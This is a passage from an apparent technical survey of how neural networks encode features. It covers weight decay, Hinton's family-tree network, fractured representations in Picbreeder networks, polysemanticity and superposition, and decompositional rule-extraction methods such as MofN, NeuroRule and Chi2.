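where $X$ holds all the training inputs, so that $W_1X$ holds all the hidden vectors. This sum is 4 for the local code and 4 for the rotated code, but about 184 for the squeezed code, whose large output weights magnify small mistakes. Robustness to weight noise rules out the squeezed code and the elephant, but it cannot distinguish the local code from the rotated one.

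The codes most robust to weight noise minimise hidden activity plus output weights, whereas weight decay minimises input weights plus output weights. The two conditions are equivalent when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but not in general. In the most robust codes for the tree example, the similarity between two items' hidden vectors depends only on how close the items are in the tree, and closer items have more similar vectors.

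Braun and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why separately trained networks, and perhaps brains, often develop similar representations. But their theory covers the weights that solve a task, not how training reaches them, so it does not prove that gradient descent will find the robust codes.

### What nonlinear units change

Most networks apply a nonlinearity to each hidden unit separately, so the choice of axes in activation space matters. In the rotated code, B's hidden vector is (−0.71, 0.71). A ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, giving (0, 0.71), and the same output weights then give 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. For ReLU units, only the permutations and positive rescalings described earlier pass through the nonlinearity unchanged for every input.

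However, the ReLU nonlinearity does not force each unit to represent one feature. A bias of 1 on both hidden units moves the rotated codes for A and B to (1.71, 1.71) and (0.29, 1.71). The ReLUs do not change these values because all four are positive. Subtracting 1.41 from the first output then restores the right answer for both inputs. The mixed code works wherever the summed inputs stay positive, though the activities are larger. Zhou and Klindt needed other conditions besides the nonlinearity to get one feature per unit.

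To test how much freedom remains in larger nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 ReLU hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, starting from small random weights. The similarities between its hidden vectors reflected the digit classes. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, displayed together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. Keeping the predicted classes is easier than keeping the entire function, but the researchers also disguised the digit classes in the similarities between hidden vectors using only changes that preserve the function exactly.

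Rescaling hidden units, duplicating them or adding idle ones can make a network more sensitive to noise in its weights, which ordinary testing would miss. In experiments with eight trained networks, these changes did not raise the test error when there was almost no noise, but as the noise increased, the altered networks deteriorated sooner than the originals. Duplicating units did less harm than the other changes because some of the noise averaged out.

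The trained network's similarities were sensible at first, and this result matters as much as the elephant picture. Gradient descent from small starting weights evidently led to a code that reflected the task, and producing the picture required a separate optimisation. Many strange codes are possible, but ordinary training may rarely find the strangest ones.

### Does weight decay concentrate a feature in one unit?

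Weight decay might seem likely to tidy a hidden code by removing unnecessary units. Whether it does depends on which weights can change. Suppose a ReLU unit carries a signal from one input to the output, and the input is always positive. If the incoming weight is $w>0$ and the outgoing weight is $v$, the strength of the path is $c = wv$. The penalty is $w^2+v^2$, and

$$w^2 + v^2 \;\ge\; 2|wv| = 2|c|$$

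because $(|w|-|v|)^2$ cannot be negative. The smallest possible penalty is therefore $2|c|$, which requires the two weights to have the same size.

Now divide the path equally among $n$ units, each carrying $c/n$. The smallest total penalty is

$$n \times 2\left|\frac{c}{n}\right| = 2|c|$$

Dividing a path among several hidden units does not change the weight-decay penalty if all their contributions have the same sign. For a path of strength 4, one unit with weights of 2 and 2 has a penalty of 8, as do four units with weights of 1 and 1. Unequal shares also add up to 8. Weight decay discourages contributions that partly cancel. Building a path of strength 1 from contributions of 3 and −2 gives a penalty of at least 10, compared with 2 for a single unit.

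The result changes if the incoming weights are fixed, for example because only the output layer is being trained. With every incoming weight set to 1, one unit needs an outgoing weight of $c$ and has a penalty of $c^2$ on that weight. Dividing the path among $n$ units gives

$$n\left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{c^2}{n}$$

For a path of strength 4, the penalty falls from 16 with one unit to 4 with four, so weight decay in this case favours spreading the signal across as many suitable units as possible.

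Hinton reported such spreading in 1986. Weight decay sometimes produced two units with very similar weights, each half as large as a single unit would need, because $(0.5w)^2 + (0.5w)^2 < w^2$. That calculation covers only one layer of weights. In the ReLU example, replacing a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 2 with two units that each have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2 raises the total penalty from 8 to 10. If both layers can adjust, all the weights can settle at 1.41, which brings the penalty back to 8. This exact balance does not hold for the logistic units in Hinton's network, so the ReLU result does not contradict his observation.

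The linear example with starting weights of 0.1 and 0.2 ended with one unit supplying a fifth of the output and the other four fifths. The squared weights sum to 2, which is already the minimum for a path of strength 1. Adding weight decay during training would shrink all the weights by the same proportion at each step, so the uneven division would not change.

### A distributed code that people could partly read

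The family-tree network that Hinton described shows that backpropagation can find a meaningful distributed code. Its task involves two families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same tree structure. Each fact consists of a person, a relationship and a second person, as in "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". There are twelve relationships, such as father, niece and aunt, and 104 combinations of a first person and a relationship have at least one correct second person.

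The input does not encode which people are similar, because each of the 24 people has a separate input unit, as does each of the 12 relationships. The person units feed into one group of six hidden units and the relationship units into another. Both groups feed a middle layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then an output unit for each person. Six units are too few for each of the 24 people to have their own, so the network has to represent each person as a pattern of activity across the units.

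Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 cases, going through them 1,500 times. Because each input unit stands for one person, anyone can examine a hidden unit in the people group by checking which people have positive or negative weights into it. Three of the six had clear interpretations:

- Unit 1 mainly separated English people from Italians.
- Unit 2 represented generation, with an intermediate activity for the middle one.
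- Unit 6 represented the branch of the family.

Most of the other units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same code as the Italian in the same position. The network could use what it learned about one family to answer questions about the other. Hinton trained it twice from different random weights and tested it on the four missing cases. It answered all four correctly in one run and three in the other. When answering, it also slightly activated the matching person in the wrong family, as one would expect if the two families share weights.

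No unit in the people group represented sex, although it may be the first feature a person would choose. Hinton explained that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is female no matter whose aunt she is. One of the six relationship units encoded this distinction. If the task had included "spouse", the first person's sex would have been useful, and the network would have been more likely to learn to represent it.

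Hinton suggested describing such a unit by listing the people for whom it is active, rather than deciding whether it really means "old". Each unit divides the people into two groups, and a code is good if its groupings make the facts easy to express. For example, a unit in a later layer might combine "the first person is old" with "the relationship joins people of the same age" to infer that the second person is old. One such rule helps with many facts, so using it takes fewer units than storing every fact separately.

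The experiment was unusually favourable to interpretation because the domain was small and regular, the inputs had names, and the hidden layer was narrow. Hinton also added weight decay specifically to make the weights easier to read; without it, the network reached negligible error after only 573 passes through the data. Despite these advantages, half of the units in the people group received no clear label.

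### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. It compares networks that produce the same picture but developed in very different ways. The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors selected pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks that had drawn them to produce new pictures. Nobody had to work towards a fixed target, and the networks could grow by adding units and connections.

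Each network produces one image. Its inputs are a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and its outputs specify the pixel's colour. The image made by computing every pixel shows the network's complete behaviour. Each hidden unit's activity over the same pixels is also an image, so one can see the whole hidden code without choosing test examples.

The main comparison uses a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network that produces the picture into an equivalent network with regular layers, then trained the same architecture from new random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

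In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some units correspond to the outline of the skull, and others to its eyes, nose or mouth. The gradient-trained network has irregular, finely patterned hidden images, and the two sides become symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers. Changing one weight in the evolved network alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink, whereas changing a weight in the gradient-trained network usually distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry.

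Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of code a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate parts of the network handle what should be one concept, such as the shared shape of the skull's two sides. "Entangled" means that things that should vary independently affect each other. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such codes, even in large models, and that the codes may make it harder for a network to generalise, create new things and keep learning.

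A rotation like the one in the earlier example is unlikely to explain by itself why the trained network's code looks disorganised. Kumar and colleagues checked whether the network has a tidy code that doesn't line up with its units. They examined the activations along the directions of greatest variation instead of unit by unit, and moved the weights in random directions instead of changing them one at a time. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the evolved skull continued to change in meaningful ways. They also found fractured codes in networks with only ReLU units.

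### How far the skull result generalises

The two skull codes clearly differ, but the comparison is weak evidence that gradient descent is the cause. The evolved network also grew gradually, was selected by people, and gained its parts in a different order. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between iterations 20 and 36, long before the picture resembled a skull, and later networks inherited it. Kumar and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which evolution towards a fixed Picbreeder image, without human selection, produced larger and apparently more redundant networks. This suggests that the fixed target, rather than gradients, may be the cause.

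The choice of pictures also favours the evolved networks. Each target picture came from a network that people had selected over many generations, so a compact network for drawing it already existed. Little in the task pushes gradient descent towards such a network, because the training set contains every pixel, leaving no new cases where a shared rule for both sides would help. In the family-tree task, by contrast, the network had to encode two families with the same structure in six units. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a more unified code, but they did not test this.

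Their evidence about language models is mostly indirect. They report that GPT-3 (2020) correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 answered correctly in both cases. GPT-3's failure could come from separate counting procedures, but their skull experiment shows why outputs are an unreliable guide to what happens inside a network. More direct evidence comes from research they cite on a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which tracked the board partly through narrow rules that applied to particular squares. This resembles fracture, though there was no Othello network with identical behaviour and a cleaner code to compare it with.

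Later experiments show that the result depends on the architecture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved Picbreeder network but randomized the weights of its connections. Gradient descent then produced partly symmetric hidden images. In another experiment, they trained a densely connected network, repeatedly removed one of each pair of units with very similar images, and retrained the rest. This pruning reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its hidden images simpler and more symmetric. Three other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect.

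Do and colleagues measured how many of a network's weights they could disturb while an image-recognition model still identified the picture the network drew. For each picture, that number peaked at a particular depth and fell when the network had fewer or more layers. The measure is rough because it also counts weights that have no effect on the picture. Their explanation fits how backpropagation distributes errors. In a wide network, many units receive parts of the same correction, so none gets a clear signal to specialise. When they trained one network to draw three pictures, its units lost their clear roles, so adding more pictures may not be enough to unify a code.

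Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, repeated the comparison with a butterfly and again found irregular codes after ordinary training. The replication is not fully independent, because two of its authors also worked on the skull study. With an added error term that rewards regular hidden activity, gradient descent produced more symmetric hidden images, though not from every random start. The networks trained with this term drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the one trained without it.

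## Why one unit comes to respond to several unrelated things

Some units in Hinton's family-tree network had no clear label, while units in larger networks often fit several unrelated labels. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. One unit responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and a third to hedge mazes and toy terriers. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and units that respond to one coherent feature monosemantic.

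Whether a unit counts as monosemantic or polysemantic depends partly on the observer. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species. But no obvious category includes both lipstick and wild boars. A unit may respond to both because the features lie along directions that do not line up with the units, because the layer represents more features than it has units, or because the random starting weights put two features on one unit while others were free.

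### Directions that do not line up with the units

The simplest case is the rotated code in the previous section, whose directions for A and B are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the units. The dot product of the hidden vector with either direction still gives that feature's value exactly. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* explains polysemantic units in this way, as a result of describing the same points with different axes.

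How well this explanation works depends on the layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, successive layers add their results to a shared vector called the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on its units one at a time, so nothing pushes features to line up with them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying a ReLU to each unit in a layer encourages features to line up with the units but does not guarantee it. The ResNet50 units come after a ReLU, so a free choice of axes is a less natural explanation for them than for units in a residual stream.

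Rotation also cannot create extra room. A layer with $m$ units has space for at most $m$ directions at right angles to each other.

### More features than units

In superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has units, some feature directions must overlap. The usual model writes the hidden vector as a sum of feature values times feature directions:

$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

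Here $d$ is the number of features, $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its direction. If all directions have length 1, the dot product of $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{w}_i$ is

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{h} = f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,f_j$$

The second term is interference, the amount that other active features add to the reading of feature $i$. A careful choice of directions can spread it out but cannot remove it. The squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, come to at least $d(d-m)/m$, a classical lower bound given in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). For five directions in a plane this is 7.5, which a regular pentagon achieves. In a space with many dimensions, each overlap can be very small, and the number of directions that fit with every overlap below a fixed limit grows exponentially with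 $m$.

Sparsity makes overlap between features tolerable, but only when the readout is nonlinear. In the smallest example in the survey by Shi and colleagues, two independent features are each on with probability $p$, and a single linear unit stores both as $h = f_1 - f_2$. The readouts are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second.

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $h$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ | Probability |
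|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $(1-p)^2$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | $p(1-p)$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $p^2$ |

Only the last row is wrong. The expected squared error for each feature is therefore $p^2$, while the feature's variance is $p(1-p)$, so the share of the variance that the readout explains is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

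This is 0.89 if each feature is on 10% of the time and 0.99 if each is on 1% of the time. It approaches 1 as the features get rarer.

A linear readout does not improve in this way. Each feature contributes half of the variation in $h$, and no multiple of $h$ plus a constant can separate them. The best linear estimate of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$, which explains half the variance of $f_1$ for every $p$. With $p = 0.01$, it gives 0.51 when only the first feature is on and −0.49 when only the second is on. A poor score for a linear readout therefore does not show that a feature is absent from a layer.

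The alternative is to use the unit only for $f_1$ and always guess 0 for $f_2$. The total expected error is then $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for sharing, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.1$, the error is 0.1 without sharing and 0.02 with it.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours to illustrate the limits of sharing dimensions. Red, green and blue point to the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Pure red gives dot products of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 with the three colours, and a ReLU recovers it exactly by setting the negative values to zero. Equal amounts of red and green give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU recovers both colours at half strength. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so white falls on the same point as black and no readout can tell them apart.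 If at most two of the three colours are active together, each point in the plane represents only one colour.

### Superposition in trained toy models

These codes are designed by hand. Elhage and colleagues showed that gradient descent finds similar ones. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the features into fewer hidden units and rebuild them:

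$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{f}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{f}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers had marked as important.

With five features and two hidden units, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, the network represented the two most important features in one dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs, as in $h = f_1 - f_2$. At 90%, the directions for all five features formed a pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a positive overlap of 0.31, which a ReLU alone does not remove, so the network learned negative biases that cancel small readings. Without the final ReLU, the network never represented more features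 than it had units.

When researchers varied how rare and how important two features were in a model with one unit, the best solution jumped between dropping a feature, giving it the unit to itself and storing both. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) derives a threshold for a simpler model with a quadratic objective. Sharing can help only if the features' kurtosis, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare large values, is above 3, the value for a bell curve. An on-off feature that is on a fraction $p$ of the time has a kurtosis of $1/(p(1-p))-3$, so it passes the threshold if it is on less than about 21% of the time. Even then, the most important features keep a dimension to themselves and the least important ones are dropped.

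The toy models also suggest why the things that share a unit are often unrelated. When two features never occurred together, the networks of Elhage and colleagues tended to give them opposite directions, because overlap between them then added no error. Features that always occurred together tended to get directions at right angles. Unrelated things such as lipstick and wild boars rarely appear in the same photograph, so a network could represent both with one unit and make few errors.

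In these first networks the hidden units were linear, so the axes had no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five hidden units, keeping the best of 1,000 runs at each level of sparsity. When features were active at least half the time, every unit represented a single feature. When they were active between 20% and 50% of the time, three units each represented one feature and the other two shared three more. Below about 8%, every unit was polysemantic. At 4% or less, each of the ten features corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of units.

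A weakness of this second model is that if its hidden units have biases, training makes those biases positive so that the ReLUs have no effect. This is the same shift that preserved the rotated code in the previous section. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

### How wide a layer needs to be

In large layers, as in the two-feature example, the answer depends on the readout. Suppose at most $k$ of the $d$ features are active at once. The first and last rows of the table come from the survey by Shi and colleagues, and the middle two come from theorems by Ivanitskiy and colleagues about on-off features. The widths omit constant factors.

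| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed weighted sum per feature | every combination of $k$ features | $k^2\log d$ |
| Weighted sums, a bias and a ReLU, with random directions | every combination of $k$ features | $k^2\log d$ |
| Weighted sums, a bias and a ReLU, with evenly spread directions | nearly all random combinations, averaging $k$ features | $k\log d$ |
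| Sparse optimisation | every combination of $k$ features | $k\log(d/k)$ |

Sparse optimisation searches, separately for each input, for a small set of active features that adds up to the hidden vector. For a single linear readout, a width of nearly $k^2$ is also necessary, at least when $k$, the number of features active at once, is small compared with $d$, the total number of features. In every row, the required width depends much more on $k$ than on $d$, because $d$ enters only through a logarithm. With a million features, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies $k^2\log d$ by 100 but $k\log(d/k)$ by only 8.

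The ReLU rows show that the choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of readout. Guaranteeing success on every combination takes far more width than succeeding on nearly all of them, which is all a network trained on typical examples needs to do. But all four results assume suitable directions, which a trained network may not have.

A network needs more width to compute with features than to store them. According to Shi and colleagues, a layer can hold $q$ on-off results, only a few of them active at once, in a width that grows like $\log q$. If depth and numerical precision are fixed, a network design that can be set to compute any ordered list of $q$ "and" combinations needs a width that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{q}$.

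### Two features on one unit by accident

Units can become polysemantic even when a layer has enough of them to give each feature its own, so limited width cannot be the whole explanation. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Incidental polysemanticity* with a network much like the first toy model, but with at least as many hidden units as features. Each training example had exactly one active feature. They added a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the total size of the hidden activities, which encourages each feature to use few units.

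At the start, random weights connect every feature to every unit. If one ignores the other features and a constant factor, the size of the weight from feature $i$ to unit $k$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,|w_{ik}|}{dt} = \big(1-\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert^2\big)\,|w_{ik}| - \lambda$$

The first term increases large weights faster than small ones, while the penalty shrinks all of them equally. Weights above the threshold $\lambda/(1-\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert^2)$ therefore grow, and weights below it shrink to zero. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a squared length of 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. It rises as the length approaches 1, until only one weight is left. The unit that happened to have the strongest connection at the start usually ends up representing the feature.

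The same unit can be the winner for two features. If their weights to that unit have the same sign, each feature also activates the other's output, and training pushes one or both weights to zero. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, so there is no error to correct. The unit then encodes both features as $h = f_1 - f_2$, even if other units are idle.

Any two features have the same winner with probability $1/m$, and their signs differ half the time. With $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, one should expect about

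$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2}\times\frac{1}{m}\times\frac12 \approx \frac{d^2}{4m}$$

polysemantic units. For 256 features this formula gives 64 in a layer of 256 units and 4 in a layer of 4,096. In experiments over that range, Lecomte and colleagues found that the counts followed the formula, including the factor of one quarter fairly closely. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 units.

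The set-up favours sharing, because two features that never occur together can share a unit with no drawback. Lecomte and colleagues consider it realistic that most unrelated features never occur together, but they did not test how the count changes when features sometimes do. The penalty on activities is also uncommon in practice, although *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper on the same mechanism, gives noise in the hidden units as another possible cause.

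The way a network is initialized can also reduce how often features share a unit. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks initialized with negative biases became more monosemantic with no increase in error, even when they had fewer units than features. So a shortage of units does not by itself determine how many of them become polysemantic.

### Telling the causes apart

If one knows the feature directions, the causes leave different traces.

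| Cause | Feature directions | Number of features | Effect of adding units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | all at right angles | at most one per unit | none by itself |
| Limited width | overlapping | more than the units | can end the sharing once there is a unit for each feature |
| Accident | some overlapping, for example opposite | can be fewer than the units | reduces the sharing slowly |

Overlap shows that rotation is not the only cause, since a rotation leaves all angles unchanged. But overlap does not distinguish limited width from accident, because $f_1 - f_2$ is the same code whether or not the layer has a spare unit. Distinguishing them requires counting the features a stated readout can recover and comparing that count with the number of units.

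Retraining from new random weights could also help distinguish accidental sharing from superposition. Accidental pairs should change from run to run, whereas Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to group features partly by which ones occur together. To repair accidental sharing, Lecomte and colleagues proposed copying the unit, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. They left open whether the final weights alone can distinguish the two kinds of sharing.

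### Evidence from large trained models

These tests are hard to apply to a large trained model because nobody has a list of its true features. Barez and colleagues conclude that in large language models superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, adopted it as a working hypothesis but listed rotation and redundancy from noisy training as alternative explanations. According to Shi and colleagues, as of 2026 nobody had measured how much each cause contributes.

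A single polysemantic unit does not show that any directions overlap or how many features the layer represents. Its labels may also be unreliable. People usually label a unit by looking at the examples that activate it most, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns among such examples about as often for random directions as for trained units. Even a well-chosen label describes only what a unit responds to, so Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic only if changing its activity also affects behaviour related to both of the concepts it responds to.

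In language models, a unit active for both river banks and financial banks may simply respond to the word "bank" before later layers determine its meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that shared word forms account for all but a small part of what standard measures attribute to superposition.

Finding more features than dimensions would be better evidence. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to describe the residual stream of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of up to 34 million directions. Fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and together they explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, but that still leaves almost 12 million, surely far more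 than the model's undisclosed width.

Those numbers fit superposition but do not establish it. Templeton and colleagues assumed superposition when they chose the method, and they also chose the size of the dictionary. A large enough dictionary can divide one feature among many entries. Barez and colleagues also note that such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

Word vectors provide similar evidence. The vector for "tie" is approximately a sum of directions, including ones related to clothing and to competition records, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues count this among the "ample evidence" for superposition in practice. The example supports the idea that vectors are sums of features, but it does not show that there are more features than dimensions, because a vector can be a sum of several directions that don't overlap.

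The case for superposition is strongest at a language model's output, where the features are known. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final hidden vector with a direction for that token. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so these directions cannot all be at right angles. Evenly spread directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of about $1/m$, and Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that the error in their toy model with strong superposition falls with width at the same rate. In open-weight language models they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Other mechanisms might produce a similar exponent, and they measured overlap only at the output layer, not in the hidden layers.

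## Extracting if-then rules by dividing up hidden activations

A rule such as "if hidden unit 3 is high, refuse the loan" doesn't help an applicant much unless someone can also say which applicants make unit 3 high. If the unit responds to several unrelated things, that explanation gets long. Huynh divides the methods for extracting if-then rules from trained networks into two main families, plus hybrids. Decompositional methods find rules for the hidden units, then join them into rules that lead from inputs to outputs. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, feeding it many inputs and fitting rules to the outputs.

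Researchers judge the resulting rules by their accuracy, their number and their fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer.

### Treating every unit as a switch

Early decompositional methods assumed that each hidden unit is either fully on or fully off. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, pointed out that a steeper logistic function makes this nearly true. Each unit then acts as a yes-or-no test, and a method can find its rules by searching for sets of incoming weights that are enough to turn it on. Suppose that unit A turns on when its weighted inputs total more than 3, and that the weights are 2 each from B, C and D and −2 from E. B, C and D together contribute 6, which is enough even if E is on. Any two of them contribute 4, which is enough only if E is off. This gives four rules: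 "B, C and D", "B and C but not E", "B and D but not E", and "C and D but not E".

Saito and Nakano (1988) and Fu (1991) used searches of this kind. A unit with 20 incoming links has over a million subsets of links, so every practical version has to limit the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik's own version extracted 322 rules from a network that recognises promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene.

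Such lists can hide a simple structure. The four rules for unit A amount to "at least three of B, C, D and not-E". Towell and Shavlik therefore developed a second method, MofN, which groups similar incoming weights for each unit, replaces the weights in each group with their average, drops groups that have no effect and readjusts the biases. Its rules agreed with the promoter network on 99% of the training examples, compared with 87% for the subset search. But on examples that the network got wrong, the MofN rules matched it only 10% of the time, so they would be a poor guide to its mistakes.

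MofN also had the advantage that its main hidden units had names before training began, because Towell and Shavlik built their networks from existing biological rules. A network trained from random weights has no such names. MofN assumes that training does not change what the named units mean.

A network's hidden units may take values between on and off. Suppose an output unit comes on when $4a_1 + 4a_2$ is more than 3, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations of two hidden units. If hidden units are always 0 or 1, the correct rule is "either unit is on". But an input that sets both to 0.4 gives a sum of 3.2, which turns the output unit on, while rounding both down to 0 predicts that it stays off. Intermediate values can also carry meaning. In Hinton's family-tree network, one unit had an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and rounding it would merge that generation with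 one of the others.

### Intervals instead of switches

Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, allowed each hidden unit several values. Their procedure became a model for later decompositional methods:

1. Train the network and remove the connections it can do without.
2. Divide each hidden unit's values into a few groups, and replace each value with its group's average.
3. Find rules that lead from combinations of these averages to a class.
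4. Find rules that lead from the inputs to each average.
5. Substitute the rules from step 4 into those from step 3, and delete contradictions and repetitions.

Lu and colleagues' main example uses artificial records of people, with nine attributes such as salary, age and house value. Group A consists of people under 40 who earn 50,000 to 100,000, those from 40 to 59 who earn 75,000 to 125,000, and those 60 or over who earn 25,000 to 75,000. The researchers coded the attributes as 86 on-off inputs and trained a network with four hidden units on 1,000 records. Pruning removed one hidden unit and left 17 of more than 350 connections. The pruned network still classified 96.3% of the training records correctly.

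The hidden units use tanh, so their values run from −1 to 1. Step 2 reduced the first unit to three values (−1, 0 and 1), the second to two (0 and 1) and the third to three (−1, 0.24 and 1). That leaves 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, few enough to calculate the output for each by hand. Five combinations lead to Group A, and three rules cover all five. One rule is that if unit 2 is 0 and unit 3 is −1, the output is Group A, whatever the value of unit 1.

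Step 4 finds inputs that produce these values. Unit 2 is at 0 when a person is under 40 and earns less than 100,000. One condition that puts unit 3 at −1 is earning no commission, which in this data set means having a salary of at least 75,000. Substituting these conditions for the values gives a readable rule: anyone under 40 who earns less than 100,000 and receives no commission belongs to Group A.

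Substitution can also increase the number of rules. Another of the three hidden rules has a condition on every unit, and each condition can be written in terms of the inputs in two ways, giving eight combinations. Four of these contradict themselves and two are special cases of others, so only two remain. The whole procedure produced four rules that together match the definition of Group A, although one is redundant. C4.5rules, a program that learns rules from data through decision trees, produced 18 rules from the same records.

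This good result depended on heavy pruning, which left no hidden unit with more than five inputs. When a unit keeps too many inputs, Lu and colleagues train another small network to predict which group the unit's value falls into, then extract rules from that network. They needed this extra step for a genetics problem with 60 attributes.

### How finely to divide a unit's values

NeuroRule controls the grouping with a closeness parameter, $\varepsilon$. The program goes through a unit's values one at a time. The first value starts a cluster, and each later value joins the nearest cluster if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of that cluster's first value. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. The program then runs the network with the cluster averages in place of the original values. If accuracy falls below the required level, the program reduces $\varepsilon$ and repeats the clustering.

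In Huynh's example from the first section, the values 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.60 and 0.64 form two clusters when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Suppose that 0.20 and 0.22 lead to class P, 0.24 leads to class Q, and the three higher values lead to class R. If the rules must make no errors, the program has to keep reducing $\varepsilon$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Clusters | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | {0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26}, {0.60, 0.64} | 2 |
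| 0.05 | {0.20, 0.22, 0.24}, {0.26}, {0.60, 0.64} | 3 |
| 0.03 | {0.20, 0.22}, {0.24, 0.26}, {0.60}, {0.64} | 4 |
| 0.01 | {0.20}, {0.22}, {0.24}, {0.26}, {0.60}, {0.64} | 6 |

Only the last row separates 0.24 from both of its neighbours. Because the same $\varepsilon$ applies everywhere, the value needed to isolate 0.24 also splits 0.60 from 0.64, which belong to the same class. Three intervals would have been enough: below 0.23, from 0.23 to 0.25, and above 0.25.

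Setiono and Liu, in *NeuroLinear*, used a method called Chi2 that can find these three intervals. It works in the opposite direction, by merging. At the start, every distinct value has its own interval. For each pair of neighbouring intervals, Chi2 calculates

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{(A_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the number of points of class $j$ in interval $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number one would expect if both intervals had the same mix of classes. The result is 0 when the mixes are identical and grows as they differ. As Kim, in *chi2 {discretization}*, the documentation of a software version, sets out the steps, the program keeps merging the pair with the lowest $\chi^2$ until every remaining pair exceeds a limit. It then changes the limit to allow more merging and repeats the process until the data contain too many inconsistencies, meaning examples that look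 the same after merging but belong to different classes.

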